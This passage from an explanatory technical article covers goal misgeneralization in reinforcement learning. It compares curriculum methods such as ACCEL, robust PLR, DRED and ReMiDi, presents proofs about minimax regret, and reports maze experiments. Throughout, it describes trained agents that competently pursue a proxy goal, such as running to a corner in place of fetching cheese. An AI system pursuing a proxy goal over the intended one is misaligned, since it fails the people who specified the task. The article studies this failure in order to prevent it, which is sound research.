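| Domain randomization, full difficulty | 84.5% / 52.5% | 34.9% / 30.2% | 20.9% / 22.3% |
| Easy control | 90.2% / 55.4% | 61.6% / 38.6% | 59.5% / 28.3% |
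| Mixed control | 89.9% / 58.5% | 61.2% / 42.5% | 36.4% / 34.2% |
| Robotics curriculum | 87.7% / 58.9% | 62.3% / 45.8% | 60.1% / 42.8% |
| Robust PLR | 86.9% / 55.1% | 45.9% / 38.3% | 33.5% / 37.0% |
| Robust PLR with learnability | 86.3% / 55.9% | 45.1% / 40.5% | 31.1% / 45.2% |
| ACCEL | 90.5% / 57.5% | 53.7% / 45.1% | 54.7% / 38.3% |
| PAIRED | 81.7% / 50.4% | 28.9% / 37.3% | 23.0% / 27.1% |

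On the random terrains, easy levels alone can explain ACCEL's advantage over ordinary domain randomization. The easy control did about as well as ACCEL on W01-TEK and had higher averages on the other two robots. But this test favours the easy control because its difficulty, 0.25, is close to what that control trained on. On the unfamiliar terrain types, ACCEL beat the easy control by 2 to 10 percentage points, so its choice of later levels probably helped. Its lead over the mixed control was smaller, and on W01-TEK the mixed control did slightly better.

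Robust PLR started with full-difficulty terrains, so easy levels can't explain its gains over domain randomization on Go1 and Barkour. But it showed no such gain on the other three robots at difficulty 0.25. Across 20 combinations of robot and test, the robotics curriculum was the best method or not significantly worse than the best in 13, ACCEL in 11, and Robust PLR and ordinary domain randomization in none. These counts are approximate, because each method had five runs and Gilewicz and colleagues did not correct for the many comparisons. The Go1 and Barkour robots were also still improving when training ended.

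### Levels that drift away from the target

A curriculum can also teach an agent things that are wrong for the levels it will eventually face. *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post from the group behind DRED, gives the example of an agent that must find the exit of a cave. In the caves it will eventually face, plants tend to grow near the exit and lava deep inside, so the agent should search toward plants. But a UED method can generate any arrangement of squares. It might systematically put lava near the exit because this makes the levels harder, which would teach the agent to search in the wrong direction.

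Garcin and colleagues developed Data-Regularised Environment Design (DRED) to limit this drift. DRED needs a starting set of levels from the target distribution. A generative model learns to represent each level as a list of numbers, then makes each new level by blending the lists of two existing ones. Generated levels match the target distribution imperfectly and do the most harm early in training, so DRED introduces them gradually.

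Agents trained with DRED did better on new levels from the target distribution than agents trained only on the starting set. Robust PLR and ACCEL drifted away from this distribution early in training and did poorly on both the starting set and the new levels, even when their buffers initially contained the starting set. On harder levels that followed the same rules but had slightly different statistics, DRED did two to three times as well as the next best method.

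Whether drift is harmful depends on what the designer wants the agent to learn. In the cave, plants are a useful clue to where the exit is, but going toward them is also a possible proxy goal. A level with plants far from the exit makes the clue less reliable but encourages the agent to pursue the exit itself. If every maze in the starting set had its cheese in the corner, DRED would probably keep it there, because it is designed to preserve such patterns, while ACCEL could move it. A method that does better on the target distribution could therefore be worse at correcting a proxy goal.

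The post also criticizes minimax regret as an explanation of why agents succeed on new levels. With a finite set of training levels, an agent could recognize each one and follow a memorized solution. It would then have zero regret on the whole set, with no guarantee about its behaviour on other levels. For example, a mouse could learn to fetch the cheese in 100 familiar distinguishing mazes and still run to the corner in every new one. Achieving zero regret this way would be harder if the curriculum kept supplying new distinguishing mazes.

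### Why a faulty score matters more for rare levels

The evidence supports choosing levels to improve capability in some settings, but the best method varies with the task, and a flawed score can significantly hurt performance. A moderately flawed score may still be good enough, because many different levels can teach the same skill. If the score overlooks one maze with a difficult dead end, the agent can learn from another.

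Levels that expose a proxy goal may be much harder to replace. Suppose a generator proposes 100,000 mazes, and in 100 of them the cheese is away from the corner. A score selects 90 of these, along with 1% of the ordinary mazes, or 999. Most of the selected mazes are false alarms, but the share with the cheese away from the corner has risen from 0.1% to about 8%, which could be enough to teach the mouse to go to the cheese.

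Another score might select the same 999 ordinary mazes but give zero to every maze that the mouse never solves. If the mouse always fails when the cheese is away from the corner, this score would select no distinguishing mazes, so under robust PLR the mouse would never practise in a maze that could correct its goal. Its benchmark results could still improve as much as with the first score.

Rutherford and colleagues' worst-case test would be more likely to reveal the problem. A sample of 10,000 mazes from this generator would include about 10 in which the cheese is away from the corner. A mouse that failed those 10 and solved the rest would have an average success rate of 99.9%, but zero on its worst 0.1% of mazes. That zero alone would not rule out a capability failure.

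## Proofs about expected return and minimax regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy with low worst-case regret can't pursue a proxy at the expense of the true goal, provided that training comes close to the optimum and the available levels include every situation the agent will face later. If it could, even a perfect measure of regret would be of little use. They also proved that a policy with a nearly perfect average return can pursue the wrong goal. Both proofs are short, and their definitions and assumptions matter more than the algebra.

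### Which levels separate two goals

Let R be the true reward and R̃ a proxy reward, such as +1 for reaching the corner. V^R(π;θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ under R, and V^R(π;Λ) is the average of this return over levels drawn from a distribution Λ. The theory assumes a finite number of levels and, initially, a policy that sees the whole level, as the mouse does in Cheese in the Corner.

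A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy π̃ that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a constant C:

$$V^{R}(\tilde\pi;\theta)\;<\;\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)-C .$$

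Because one such policy is enough, the classification of some levels may be unexpected. If walls cut the mouse off from the corner but not from the cheese, no policy can reach the corner, so all policies are equally good at the proxy goal. Some of these policies avoid the cheese, so the level is distinguishing. If walls seal off the cheese instead, every policy earns zero and the level is non-distinguishing, wherever the cheese is.

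In Cheese in the Corner, the best return is at least 0.88 in any maze where the mouse can reach the cheese. A mouse that ignores the cheese therefore falls short by more than 0.8, so C = 0.8 is a suitable value. Every level belongs to one of the two classes when C is 0, but a larger C leaves some levels in neither. In a maze with keys and chests, for example, a mouse that collects all the keys first might still open every chest, only ten steps later than the best policy would.

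Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the move from training to deployment as a change in the mix of levels. In training, a share α of the levels is C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, a larger share, β, is C-distinguishing. The most worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### Theorem 1: a high average return is not enough

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximize the average return on a fixed distribution of levels, and it always stops a little short. Let ε (epsilon) be the largest shortfall that training might leave, and scale the rewards so that all returns lie between 0 and 1. Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π with three properties. It is optimal for the proxy on the deployment levels, and it also satisfies

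$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}})\ge \max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}})-\varepsilon,\qquad V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})<\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})-\beta C .$$

In other words, training could accept this policy as good enough, although it pursues the proxy and does badly in deployment. The proof constructs the policy:

1. Since a policy sees the level, it can behave differently in each one. In every C-distinguishing level, let π follow a proxy-optimal policy that falls short by more than C. The definition guarantees that one exists. In all other levels, let π follow any proxy-optimal policy.
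2. In training, π loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, where proxy-optimal behaviour is also truly optimal. In the other levels it loses at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average shortfall is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε.
3. In deployment, π loses more than C in a share β of the levels and nothing in the rest, so its average shortfall is more than βC.

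Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes and in all deployment mazes, so α = 0.01 and β = 1. Let ε be 0.02 and C be 0.8. The corner-seeking mouse falls short by at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance of 0.02, but by more than 0.8 in deployment. If the cheese were away from the corner in only half of the deployment mazes, the mouse's average shortfall in deployment would still be more than 0.4.

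The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. A mouse that always fetches the cheese also has a training return within 0.02 of the best. Whether training produces this mouse or the other one depends on inductive biases, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out of the model. The result is therefore consistent with the CoinRun experiments of Langosco and colleagues, in which placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization.

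By the same arithmetic, if the total training shortfall is at most ε, the average shortfall within the distinguishing training levels is at most ε/α. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, this is 0.1, which rules out a mouse that always ignores the cheese. So a high enough average return can make up for the rarity of these levels, but ε has to be much smaller than α. When α is 0, no average return is high enough, and Theorem 1 applies even if ε is also 0.

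### Theorem 2: low worst-case regret is enough

The alternative objective, minimax expected regret, is the one in PAIRED's guarantee, the smallest possible worst-case regret. It makes no difference whether the worst case is a single level or a distribution Λ, because the worst distribution can simply consist of the agent's worst level. Let G^R(π;Λ) be the average regret of π on levels from Λ. Suppose training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε above the lowest possible value. Theorem 2 states that this policy is within ε of the best return on every distribution over the level space:

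$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda)-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every }\Lambda .$$

The proof also has three steps:

1. Take a best policy for each level and combine them into one policy π*, which looks at the level and then acts as the best policy for it would. Its regret is zero in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on its worst distribution, and so on every distribution, including the deployment one.
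3. Because π* achieves the best return in every level, it also achieves the best average return on any distribution. Average regret is therefore just the best average return minus the policy's own, and this difference is at most ε.

The main proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues is slightly incomplete as written. Its last step shows that for each distribution some policy has zero regret. This doesn't rule out that different distributions need different policies, in which case the lowest worst-case regret might be above zero. They close the gap elsewhere in the appendix, where they construct π* to prove another result.

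Two imperfect mice show how the objectives differ. One always takes the shortest path to the corner and never reaches cheese that lies elsewhere. The other always gets the cheese but takes 15 unnecessary steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, those steps reduce its return by at most about 0.015, assuming every maze leaves time for them. As before, α is 0.01 and β is 1.

| Mouse | Shortfall in training | Worst-case regret | Shortfall in deployment |
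|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | up to 0.01 | about 1 | more than 0.8 |
| Fetches the cheese slowly | about 0.015 | about 0.015 | about 0.015 |

The corner-seeking mouse has a higher average return than the other mouse, but its worst-case regret is much larger. If ε is 0.02, Theorem 1 allows both mice, while Theorem 2 excludes the corner-seeker. A mouse that Theorem 2 allows can still miss a reachable piece of cheese in up to about 2.3% of its runs in any one maze, since each miss lowers its return by at least 0.88.

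But the same value of ε is much harder to reach under minimax regret. An average shortfall of 0.02 allows complete failure in 2% of mazes, while a worst-case regret of 0.02 rules it out in every maze. So the two theorems don't compare methods that have trained equally well in any practical sense. Minimax regret gives a stronger guarantee partly because it requires much more of the policy.

### Imperfect adversaries and other objectives

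Theorem 2 assumes that the policy faces its true worst case, while a real adversary may miss it. Suppose the adversary settles on a distribution Λ whose regret is within δ (delta) of the highest possible, and the agent's regret on Λ is within ε of the lowest possible, which is zero. Then

$$\max_{\Lambda'}G^R(\pi;\Lambda')\;\le\;G^R(\pi;\Lambda)+\delta\;\le\;\varepsilon+\delta .$$

The adversary's shortfall adds to the agent's, so if ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, the policy is within 0.07 of the best return on any distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues get the same kind of sum when the adversary chooses its levels after seeing the policy.

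The bound can also become useless. If the adversary supplies only mazes with the cheese in the corner, a corner-seeking mouse has no regret in them, so ε is 0 and the mouse appears to have finished learning. But the adversary could have raised the regret to nearly 1 by moving the cheese, so δ is nearly 1 and the bound allows almost any return in deployment. A regret score that overlooks mazes the mouse never solves can have the same effect.

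Low worst-case regret is also necessary for robustness to every possible shift. If a policy is within ε of the best return on every distribution, its average regret is at most ε on each of them, so its worst-case regret is at most ε. This holds however the policy was trained, and domain randomization could in principle produce such a policy too. A designer who cares only about one known deployment distribution can train on that distribution.

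Together with Theorem 2, this means that low worst-case regret is equivalent to good performance on every distribution when the agent sees the whole level. Theorem 2 is therefore useful mainly because it turns a requirement about unknown future levels into an objective a training algorithm can pursue. It doesn't show how hard that requirement is to meet.

Training against a hostile adversary instead maximizes the agent's return in the worst level, which gives no protection against goal misgeneralization when even the best policy earns little in some levels. In Cheese in the Corner, walls seal off the cheese in about 18% of the random corner mazes. Every policy earns zero in these mazes, so every policy has a worst-case return of zero and is optimal under this objective, including a mouse that seeks the corner and one that never moves. Similarly, if the best possible return in the least rewarding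 level is 0.3, a policy that achieves it needs to earn only 0.3 in every other level to be optimal, even where 0.98 is possible.

The problem arises only from levels where even the best possible return is low. If the cheese were always within reach, the best return would be at least 0.88 in every maze. A policy that maximized its worst-case return would then have to earn at least that much in every maze, which would rule out the corner-seeker. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested the worst-case-return objective experimentally, and it failed badly.

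### What Theorem 2 takes for granted

The statement of Theorem 2 includes the proxy reward, α, β and C, but its proof uses none of them. The theorem is a general result about robustness. It rules out any large shortfall in return, whether the mouse ran to the corner, got lost or stood still, so it gives no separate protection against wrong goals. A mouse might always head for the cheese but get lost in one complicated maze where the cheese is within reach. Although its goal is correct, its worst-case regret is then at least 0.88, and the theorem guarantees very little about its return in deployment. For safety, we might prefer an agent that sometimes gets lost to one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal, but worst-case regret doesn't distinguish these failures if they reduce return by the same amount.

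The guarantee applies only to distributions over the level space, so that space must include the situations the agent will meet in deployment. If the simulator can't place the cheese outside the corner, no policy incurs regret for ignoring cheese elsewhere. The same is true of deployment mazes larger than any the simulator can build, or with unfamiliar objects. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that simulators, and more recently generative models of environments, can provide a very wide range of situations. But they say that if no available level separates the goals, other assumptions may be necessary, such as an expert the agent can ask for help.

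The reward must also be correct in the levels that the adversary finds, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. A regret-maximizing adversary could then make matters worse. Suppose a bug affects one maze in a thousand, so that the mouse earns +1 for reaching a certain empty square and nothing for the cheese. Under domain randomization, a mouse that fetches the cheese anyway loses only about 0.001 in average return, and might never learn about the bug. But its regret in the buggy mazes is close to 1, so the adversary would choose them repeatedly until the mouse learned to go to the empty square. The adversary selects levels by regret, which can be high whether a rare level is a useful exception or a mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future work develop methods that treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels.

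Training must also get close to the minimum, but neither theorem shows that any algorithm does. Even checking whether a policy has low regret everywhere is hard in a large level space, because a researcher can test thousands of levels without finding the one where the agent fails.

### Regret that no policy can remove

Step 1 of the proof of Theorem 2 needs a policy that sees the whole level. If two levels look the same but require different actions, no policy can act optimally in both. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with a goal at the end of one arm. The agent can't see which arm has the goal, and it earns +1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for choosing the wrong one.

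The best return in either version of the T-maze is 1. An agent that always goes left has a regret of 0 when the goal is on the left and 2 when it is on the right. Choosing a side at random gives an expected return of 0, so the regret is 1 in both versions. No policy has a lower worst-case regret, so further training can't reduce it.

Now add ordinary mazes, which look different from the T-mazes and in which the agent earns 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An agent that never solves any of them has a regret of at most 0.9 there. Beukman and colleagues compare the regret of such an agent with the lowest regret possible:

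| | T-mazes | Ordinary mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Regret of the agent | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Lowest possible regret | 1.0 | 0 |
| Regret that training could still remove | 0 | 0.9 |

This agent is optimal under minimax regret, because its worst-case regret of 1 can't be any lower. An ideal adversary would show it each of the two T-mazes half the time and never an ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation. The same problem could preserve a proxy goal. A mouse that chose at random in T-mazes and ran to an empty corner in ordinary mazes would be optimal too, and the adversary would have no incentive to show it the mazes that could correct it.

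Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended Theorem 2 to cover this case. Let Φ (capital phi) be the set of policies that the agent's limited view allows, and measure regret G_Φ against the best policy in Φ for each level. The average regret on a distribution then has two parts:

$$G_{\Phi}(\pi;\Lambda)=\Bigl[\max_{\pi'\in\Phi}V(\pi';\Lambda)-V(\pi;\Lambda)\Bigr]+\min_{\pi'\in\Phi}G_{\Phi}(\pi';\Lambda).$$

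A better policy could remove the part in brackets. The last term is irreducible regret, which no policy in Φ can remove. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum is now within ε + g of the best return in deployment, where the gap g is

$$g=\min_{\pi\in\Phi}\max_{\Lambda}G_{\Phi}(\pi;\Lambda)-\min_{\pi\in\Phi}G_{\Phi}(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}).$$

In the example, the lowest worst-case regret is 1. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes, the lowest possible regret there is 0, so g is 1. The theorem then allows a policy that is exactly optimal for minimax regret to fall short by as much as 1 in deployment. Returns in these mazes never exceed 0.9, so the bound still holds but is no longer useful. If the irreducible regret in deployment were as high as in the worst case, g would be 0 and the original bound would apply again.

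### Solving the game again on the remaining levels

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, which keeps training after the worst-case regret has stopped falling:

1. Find a minimax regret policy and note which levels the adversary uses against it.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour in every sequence of observations and actions that can occur in those levels.
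3. Let the adversary choose only from the other levels, and minimize worst-case regret there without changing the fixed behaviour.
4. Repeat until an adversary has used every level.

The worst-case regret on the remaining levels can't rise at any stage, because the agent can always keep its old policy. Its regret on the earlier levels doesn't change, because its behaviour there is fixed. In the example, the second stage keeps the random choice in the T-mazes and minimizes worst-case regret in the ordinary mazes. This now rules out policies that fail in the ordinary mazes, whether through incompetence or by running to an empty corner.

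This works well when the agent can tell the remaining levels apart from the earlier ones. If an ordinary maze looked like a T-maze for the first ten steps, the policy would have to behave during those steps as it does in the T-maze. The method therefore gives the lowest worst-case regret compatible with the fixed behaviour, which may be higher than the minimum without this restriction.

Beukman and colleagues tested the idea with ReMiDi, an algorithm that runs robust PLR several times with separate level buffers. Each later buffer rejects levels that the agent can't distinguish from levels in earlier buffers. In the maze experiment, both ReMiDi and ordinary robust PLR used exact regret as their score. Robust PLR trained agents almost entirely on T-mazes, and these agents did poorly in ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi went on to train its agents on other levels after the T-mazes, and they did better.

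In another game, one of 64 levers earns +1 and the rest earn −1. The adversary can show the agent the correct lever or hide it, and hiding it multiplies the rewards by ten. An agent that guesses at random when the lever is hidden has an expected return of about −9.7, compared with a best return of 10, so its regret is about 19.7. When the correct lever is visible, regret can't exceed 2. A regret-maximizing adversary therefore hides it, even from an agent that would always pull a wrong lever when shown the correct one. ReMiDi and robust PLR both produced agents that found hidden levers about one time in 64, as expected from guessing. When the correct lever was visible, ReMiDi's agents always chose it, while robust PLR's agents failed.

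These experiments show that regret stagnation can happen, but not that it is common. Beukman and colleagues designed them to contain a lot of irreducible regret, and they say that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Imperfect regret estimates may have helped by leading adversaries away from the levels with the most irreducible regret. Better estimates would help to find levels that expose a proxy, but they could therefore also make stagnation more common in environments where the agent sees only part of the level.

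ReMiDi also requires a way to tell whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier set of levels. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their test environments, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest this kind of refinement to remedy the gap g, although the gap doesn't arise in their mazes, where the agent sees everything.

### What a curriculum teaches about hidden facts

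When an agent can't see something important, it does best by acting on how likely each possibility is. It learns these probabilities from its training levels, so a curriculum that changes the mix of levels can teach it the wrong ones. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. In the paper's introductory example, a self-driving car trains on roads with ice that is hard to see. If a curriculum often chooses icy roads because they are difficult, the car may learn to drive slowly even in fair weather.

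One of their experiments reduces the problem to a choice of fruit. An agent passes through up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct in each level, and the agent can't see which. A correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana earns 10. In the true distribution, the apple is correct 70% of the time, so always choosing the apple earns 2.1 on average and always choosing the banana earns 3.0. If a curriculum raised the apple's share to 80%, the averages would be 2.4 and 2.0, and the agent would learn to choose the apple. In training, robust PLR kept changing which fruit was more often correct, and its agents did worse than those trained with domain randomization.

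Jiang and colleagues show that this kind of bias does no harm if the agent's observations reveal all the relevant facts about the level. A mouse that can see the cheese doesn't need to know how often the cheese is in the corner. The result assumes that the curriculum still includes every level in the true distribution.

The simplest correction is to draw the hidden facts from their true distribution and let the curriculum control everything else. In the fruit example, this means fixing the apple's share at 70% while the number of rooms increases. This works well there because the hidden fact affects only the final reward. But in the icy road example, it prevents the curriculum from giving the car extra practice on ice.

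Jiang and colleagues developed SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) to allow this practice without the bias. The curriculum can choose an icy road, and the car's observations come from that road. But at each step, a second simulator draws a possible state of the road from the true distribution, given what the car has observed so far. It applies the car's action to that state, and the car learns from the resulting reward and next state. The car therefore encounters unusual situations often, but learns what to expect in them from realistic probabilities. Under the paper's assumptions, a policy that is nearly optimal for this training objective is also close to the best one in the situations that arise in every level, however rare.

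The researchers tested this on simulated Formula One tracks with invisible ice. In the true distribution, ice covers about 6% of the track on average. The table gives mean returns over 10 training runs.

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Simple correction | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

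SAMPLR did much better on very icy tracks without losing performance under normal conditions. Robust PLR's curriculum had shown the agent too little ice, the opposite of the problem in the introductory example. Jiang and colleagues think this happened because agents can earn higher returns on ice-free tracks, which leaves more room for regret. It is therefore hard to predict which way a regret-based curriculum will bias an agent.

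SAMPLR requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and the designer must know or estimate the true distribution of the hidden facts. The curriculum must also keep including every level in that distribution. Beukman and colleagues object that a regret-maximizing adversary might leave some levels out, since it can choose only levels with irreducible regret.

SAMPLR requires the true distribution, which is a serious limitation when the mouse can't see the cheese. If the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes, looking there first makes sense. A curriculum full of exceptions would weaken this habit, and SAMPLR would restore it if the designer treated the training mix as the true distribution. This would help if the deployment mazes had the same mix, but it would do harm if the cheese were usually elsewhere. To choose the right correction, the designer has to know where the cheese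 is likely to be in deployment. Theorem 2 does not require this knowledge when the mouse can see the whole maze.

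## The direct test in three grid-world mazes

Theorem 2 assumes that an adversary finds the levels with the highest regret and that the agent then learns to do well in them. To test whether existing methods come close enough to these assumptions, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three maze tasks, each with a known proxy goal, and varied the share of levels that distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. Agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up roughly 1% to 10% of training, depending on the task. Robust PLR and ACCEL usually taught the intended goal with smaller shares. But in one task, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate regret from the agent's own results.

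### Three tasks with a known proxy

The tasks are simplified versions of the games that Langosco and colleagues altered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote them from scratch in JAX, a programming framework that can simulate many mazes at once on a graphics processor, instead of using Procgen. All three tasks use a 13-by-13 grid with randomly scattered walls, whereas Procgen's mazes vary in size and come from a more elaborate algorithm. The network receives separate grids of ones and zeros for the walls, the mouse and each kind of object, rather than a picture.

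| Task | Source of reward | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese in a random place |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish, in a random place | Cheese and dish each in a random place |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

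Cheese on a Dish adapts Maze II, where the test levels separated the colour of the old goal from its shape. An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or the dish, so a mouse that goes to the dish first never gets the cheese. To make the dish the more tempting target, the researchers repeated its position on six grids and showed the cheese's position on only one.

In Keys and Chests, opening a chest earns +1 and uses up one key. Every level has only three of the scarcer object, so the mouse can open at most three chests. The two types of level are less clearly distinct than in the cheese tasks, because even the best policy may make a short detour for an extra key, and in some layouts all the keys are on the way to the chests.

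Discounting also lowers the return only slightly when a mouse collects useless keys. If the best policy opens its chests at steps 20, 40 and 60, its return is 2.89. A mouse that first spends 60 steps on useless keys and then opens the same chests still gets 2.72. The reduction becomes large only if the 128 steps run out while chests are still closed.

During training, each new level came from the distinguishing generator with probability α and from the ordinary one otherwise. The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10% and added 0% and 100% as baselines. They then tested each agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

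That generator also produces some levels that don't distinguish the goals. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of the generator's mazes, and the cheese lands in the corner by chance in about one in 169. The real share of distinguishing levels is therefore slightly below the stated α. Even a perfect mouse would fail some of the tests, so agents trained with α at 100% show what is realistically achievable.

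### Two ways of scoring regret

All the agents learned with PPO and, like the agents in the original demonstrations, had no memory. Training lasted 200 million steps in the cheese tasks and 400 million in Keys and Chests. In each round, the program ran 256 mazes in parallel for 128 steps, so domain randomization used about 1.6 million mazes in 200 million steps. About 16,000 of these came from the distinguishing generator when α was 1%, and about 16 when α was 0.001%.

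Robust PLR and ACCEL stored up to 4,096 levels in their buffers. ACCEL also made 12 small edits to copies of the levels it replayed. In the main experiments, an edit could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting position, and in Keys and Chests it could also move a key or a chest. These edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one or the reverse, so ACCEL could use them to produce more distinguishing levels only after it had found one.

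Both methods need a regret score, and the researchers tried two:

$$\hat G_{\text{max-latest}}=\hat V_{\max}(\theta)-\hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta),\qquad \hat G_{\text{oracle-latest}}=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-\hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta).$$

Here V̂_latest is the average return from the current policy's latest runs in level θ, and V̂_max is the highest return the agent has achieved there.

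Max-latest resembles maximum Monte Carlo, but it subtracts the return the mouse got instead of the value function's prediction. A value function that has learned the proxy therefore can't distort the score. But like maximum Monte Carlo, max-latest can identify a distinguishing maze only after the mouse has reached the cheese there. The mouse is probably most likely to do this early in training, while it still wanders.

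Oracle-latest uses the best possible return, which an exact solver calculates. In the cheese tasks, the solver only needs the shortest path to the cheese. (In Cheese on a Dish, it treats a separate dish as a wall, because stepping on the dish ends the episode.)

Keys and Chests takes more work:

1. The solver lists every way to pick three keys and three chests and every order of collecting them in which the mouse has a key for each chest. This gives 21,600 sequences.
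2. For each sequence, it adds up the shortest distances from one object to the next to find out when the mouse would open each chest. It leaves out any chest that the mouse would reach too late.
3. It calculates the discounted return of each sequence and keeps the highest.

The mouse might run over another key or chest on the way, but this can only raise its return, and another sequence on the list then describes what it actually did. The highest return on the list is therefore exact.

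### How rare the distinguishing levels could be

With domain randomization, the mouse pursued the proxy in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until α reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, an α of about 1% was enough for it to learn the intended goal.

The regret-based methods generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, both methods taught the mouse to fetch the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, whichever score they used, and some combinations worked with even fewer. ACCEL with the exact solver did best, working in all three tasks at every positive α the researchers tested.

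At the lowest of these, ACCEL's generator would have proposed only about 16 distinguishing mazes in a run of Cheese in the Corner, along with about 1.6 million ordinary ones. ACCEL must have found at least one of the 16, kept it and made enough copies to change what the mouse learned. Robust PLR can't make copies, and its results with max-latest were generally the weakest of the regret-based methods, apart from ACCEL's failure in Keys and Chests.

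Each of the other regret-based combinations had its own threshold, below which the mouse went back to pursuing the proxy. Theorem 2 has no such threshold because its adversary can choose any level, however rare. Robust PLR depends on its generator to supply distinguishing levels, as did this version of ACCEL, so with α at zero neither method had any to select.

The 10% threshold for domain randomization seems surprisingly high compared with the CoinRun result of Langosco and colleagues, where placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that 2% prevented it, which is a stronger claim than the original finding. The number of distinguishing levels doesn't explain the difference, because the CoinRun agent had only about 2,000 levels with a randomly placed coin, while at 1% the mouse encountered about 16,000 mazes from the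 distinguishing generator and still went to the corner.

One possible reason is that an agent running right already touches many of the misplaced coins by accident and needs only small detours to get the rest, while cheese away from the corner may require an entirely different route. The training settings also differed, with both the learning rate and the bonus for random exploration ten times as large in the CoinRun experiments as in the cheese tasks. The larger bonus can't be the whole explanation, because Keys and Chests used it too and still needed about 10%. Nobody has tested these explanations, and neither 2% nor 10% is a safe rule for other tasks.

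### Evidence that the goal was at fault

To rule out capability failures, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured the agents' true return in ordinary levels and their proxy return in distinguishing levels.

In both cheese tasks, all the agents did well in ordinary levels, whatever their training method and α. In distinguishing levels, the true and proxy returns moved in opposite directions as α changed, and the proxy return was high when the true return was low. Agents with low true returns could still navigate, but they went to the corner or the dish instead of the cheese. The evidence is especially clear in Cheese on a Dish, where an episode ends at the first object the mouse reaches and so can't count toward both returns.

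Keys and Chests has no equally natural proxy reward, so the researchers measured the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. A distinguishing level has only three chests, so a mouse that carries more than three keys is probably giving too much priority to keys. This measure is less direct, since a mouse that is bad at finding chests could also accumulate keys. Good returns in ordinary levels make that explanation less likely, because they require finding chests.

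The exception in ordinary levels was agents trained only on mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, which did worse when keys were scarce. Training only on distinguishing levels can therefore create a new weakness, at least when ordinary levels require a different skill.

### Which levels the adversary chose

If the regret-based methods work for the reason the theory gives, they should replay distinguishing levels more often than the generator proposes them. Averaged over training, the share of distinguishing levels among those each adversary selected was higher than α, the generator's share, in every case except max-latest in Keys and Chests.

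Robust PLR used the same temperature and staleness coefficient as the original PLR did on Procgen, so a few levels can have a large effect. If the score is accurate, a single maze with the cheese away from the corner can dominate training until the mouse learns to solve it.

The measured share nevertheless fell as α decreased. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of accumulating distinguishing levels when few or none arrive. Successful training could also lower the average share, because once the mouse reliably fetches the cheese, distinguishing mazes no longer have high regret and the adversary no longer gains by favoring them. A modest share over a whole run could therefore reflect either a failure to find these levels or a quick correction of the mouse's goal, and the test returns are needed to tell which.

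### Misleading scores in Keys and Chests

Max-latest failed in Keys and Chests because the best return the mouse had achieved was a poor estimate of the highest possible return. A mouse can open several chests by accident when there are 10, but is much less likely to when there are only 3. In a distinguishing level, the mouse may never have had a good run to compare with its usual performance.

Suppose a mouse collects so many keys that it has never opened more than one chest in one distinguishing level. In an ordinary level, it usually does fairly well and has done very well once.

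| Level | Best possible return | Best return so far | Latest return | Max-latest | Oracle-latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
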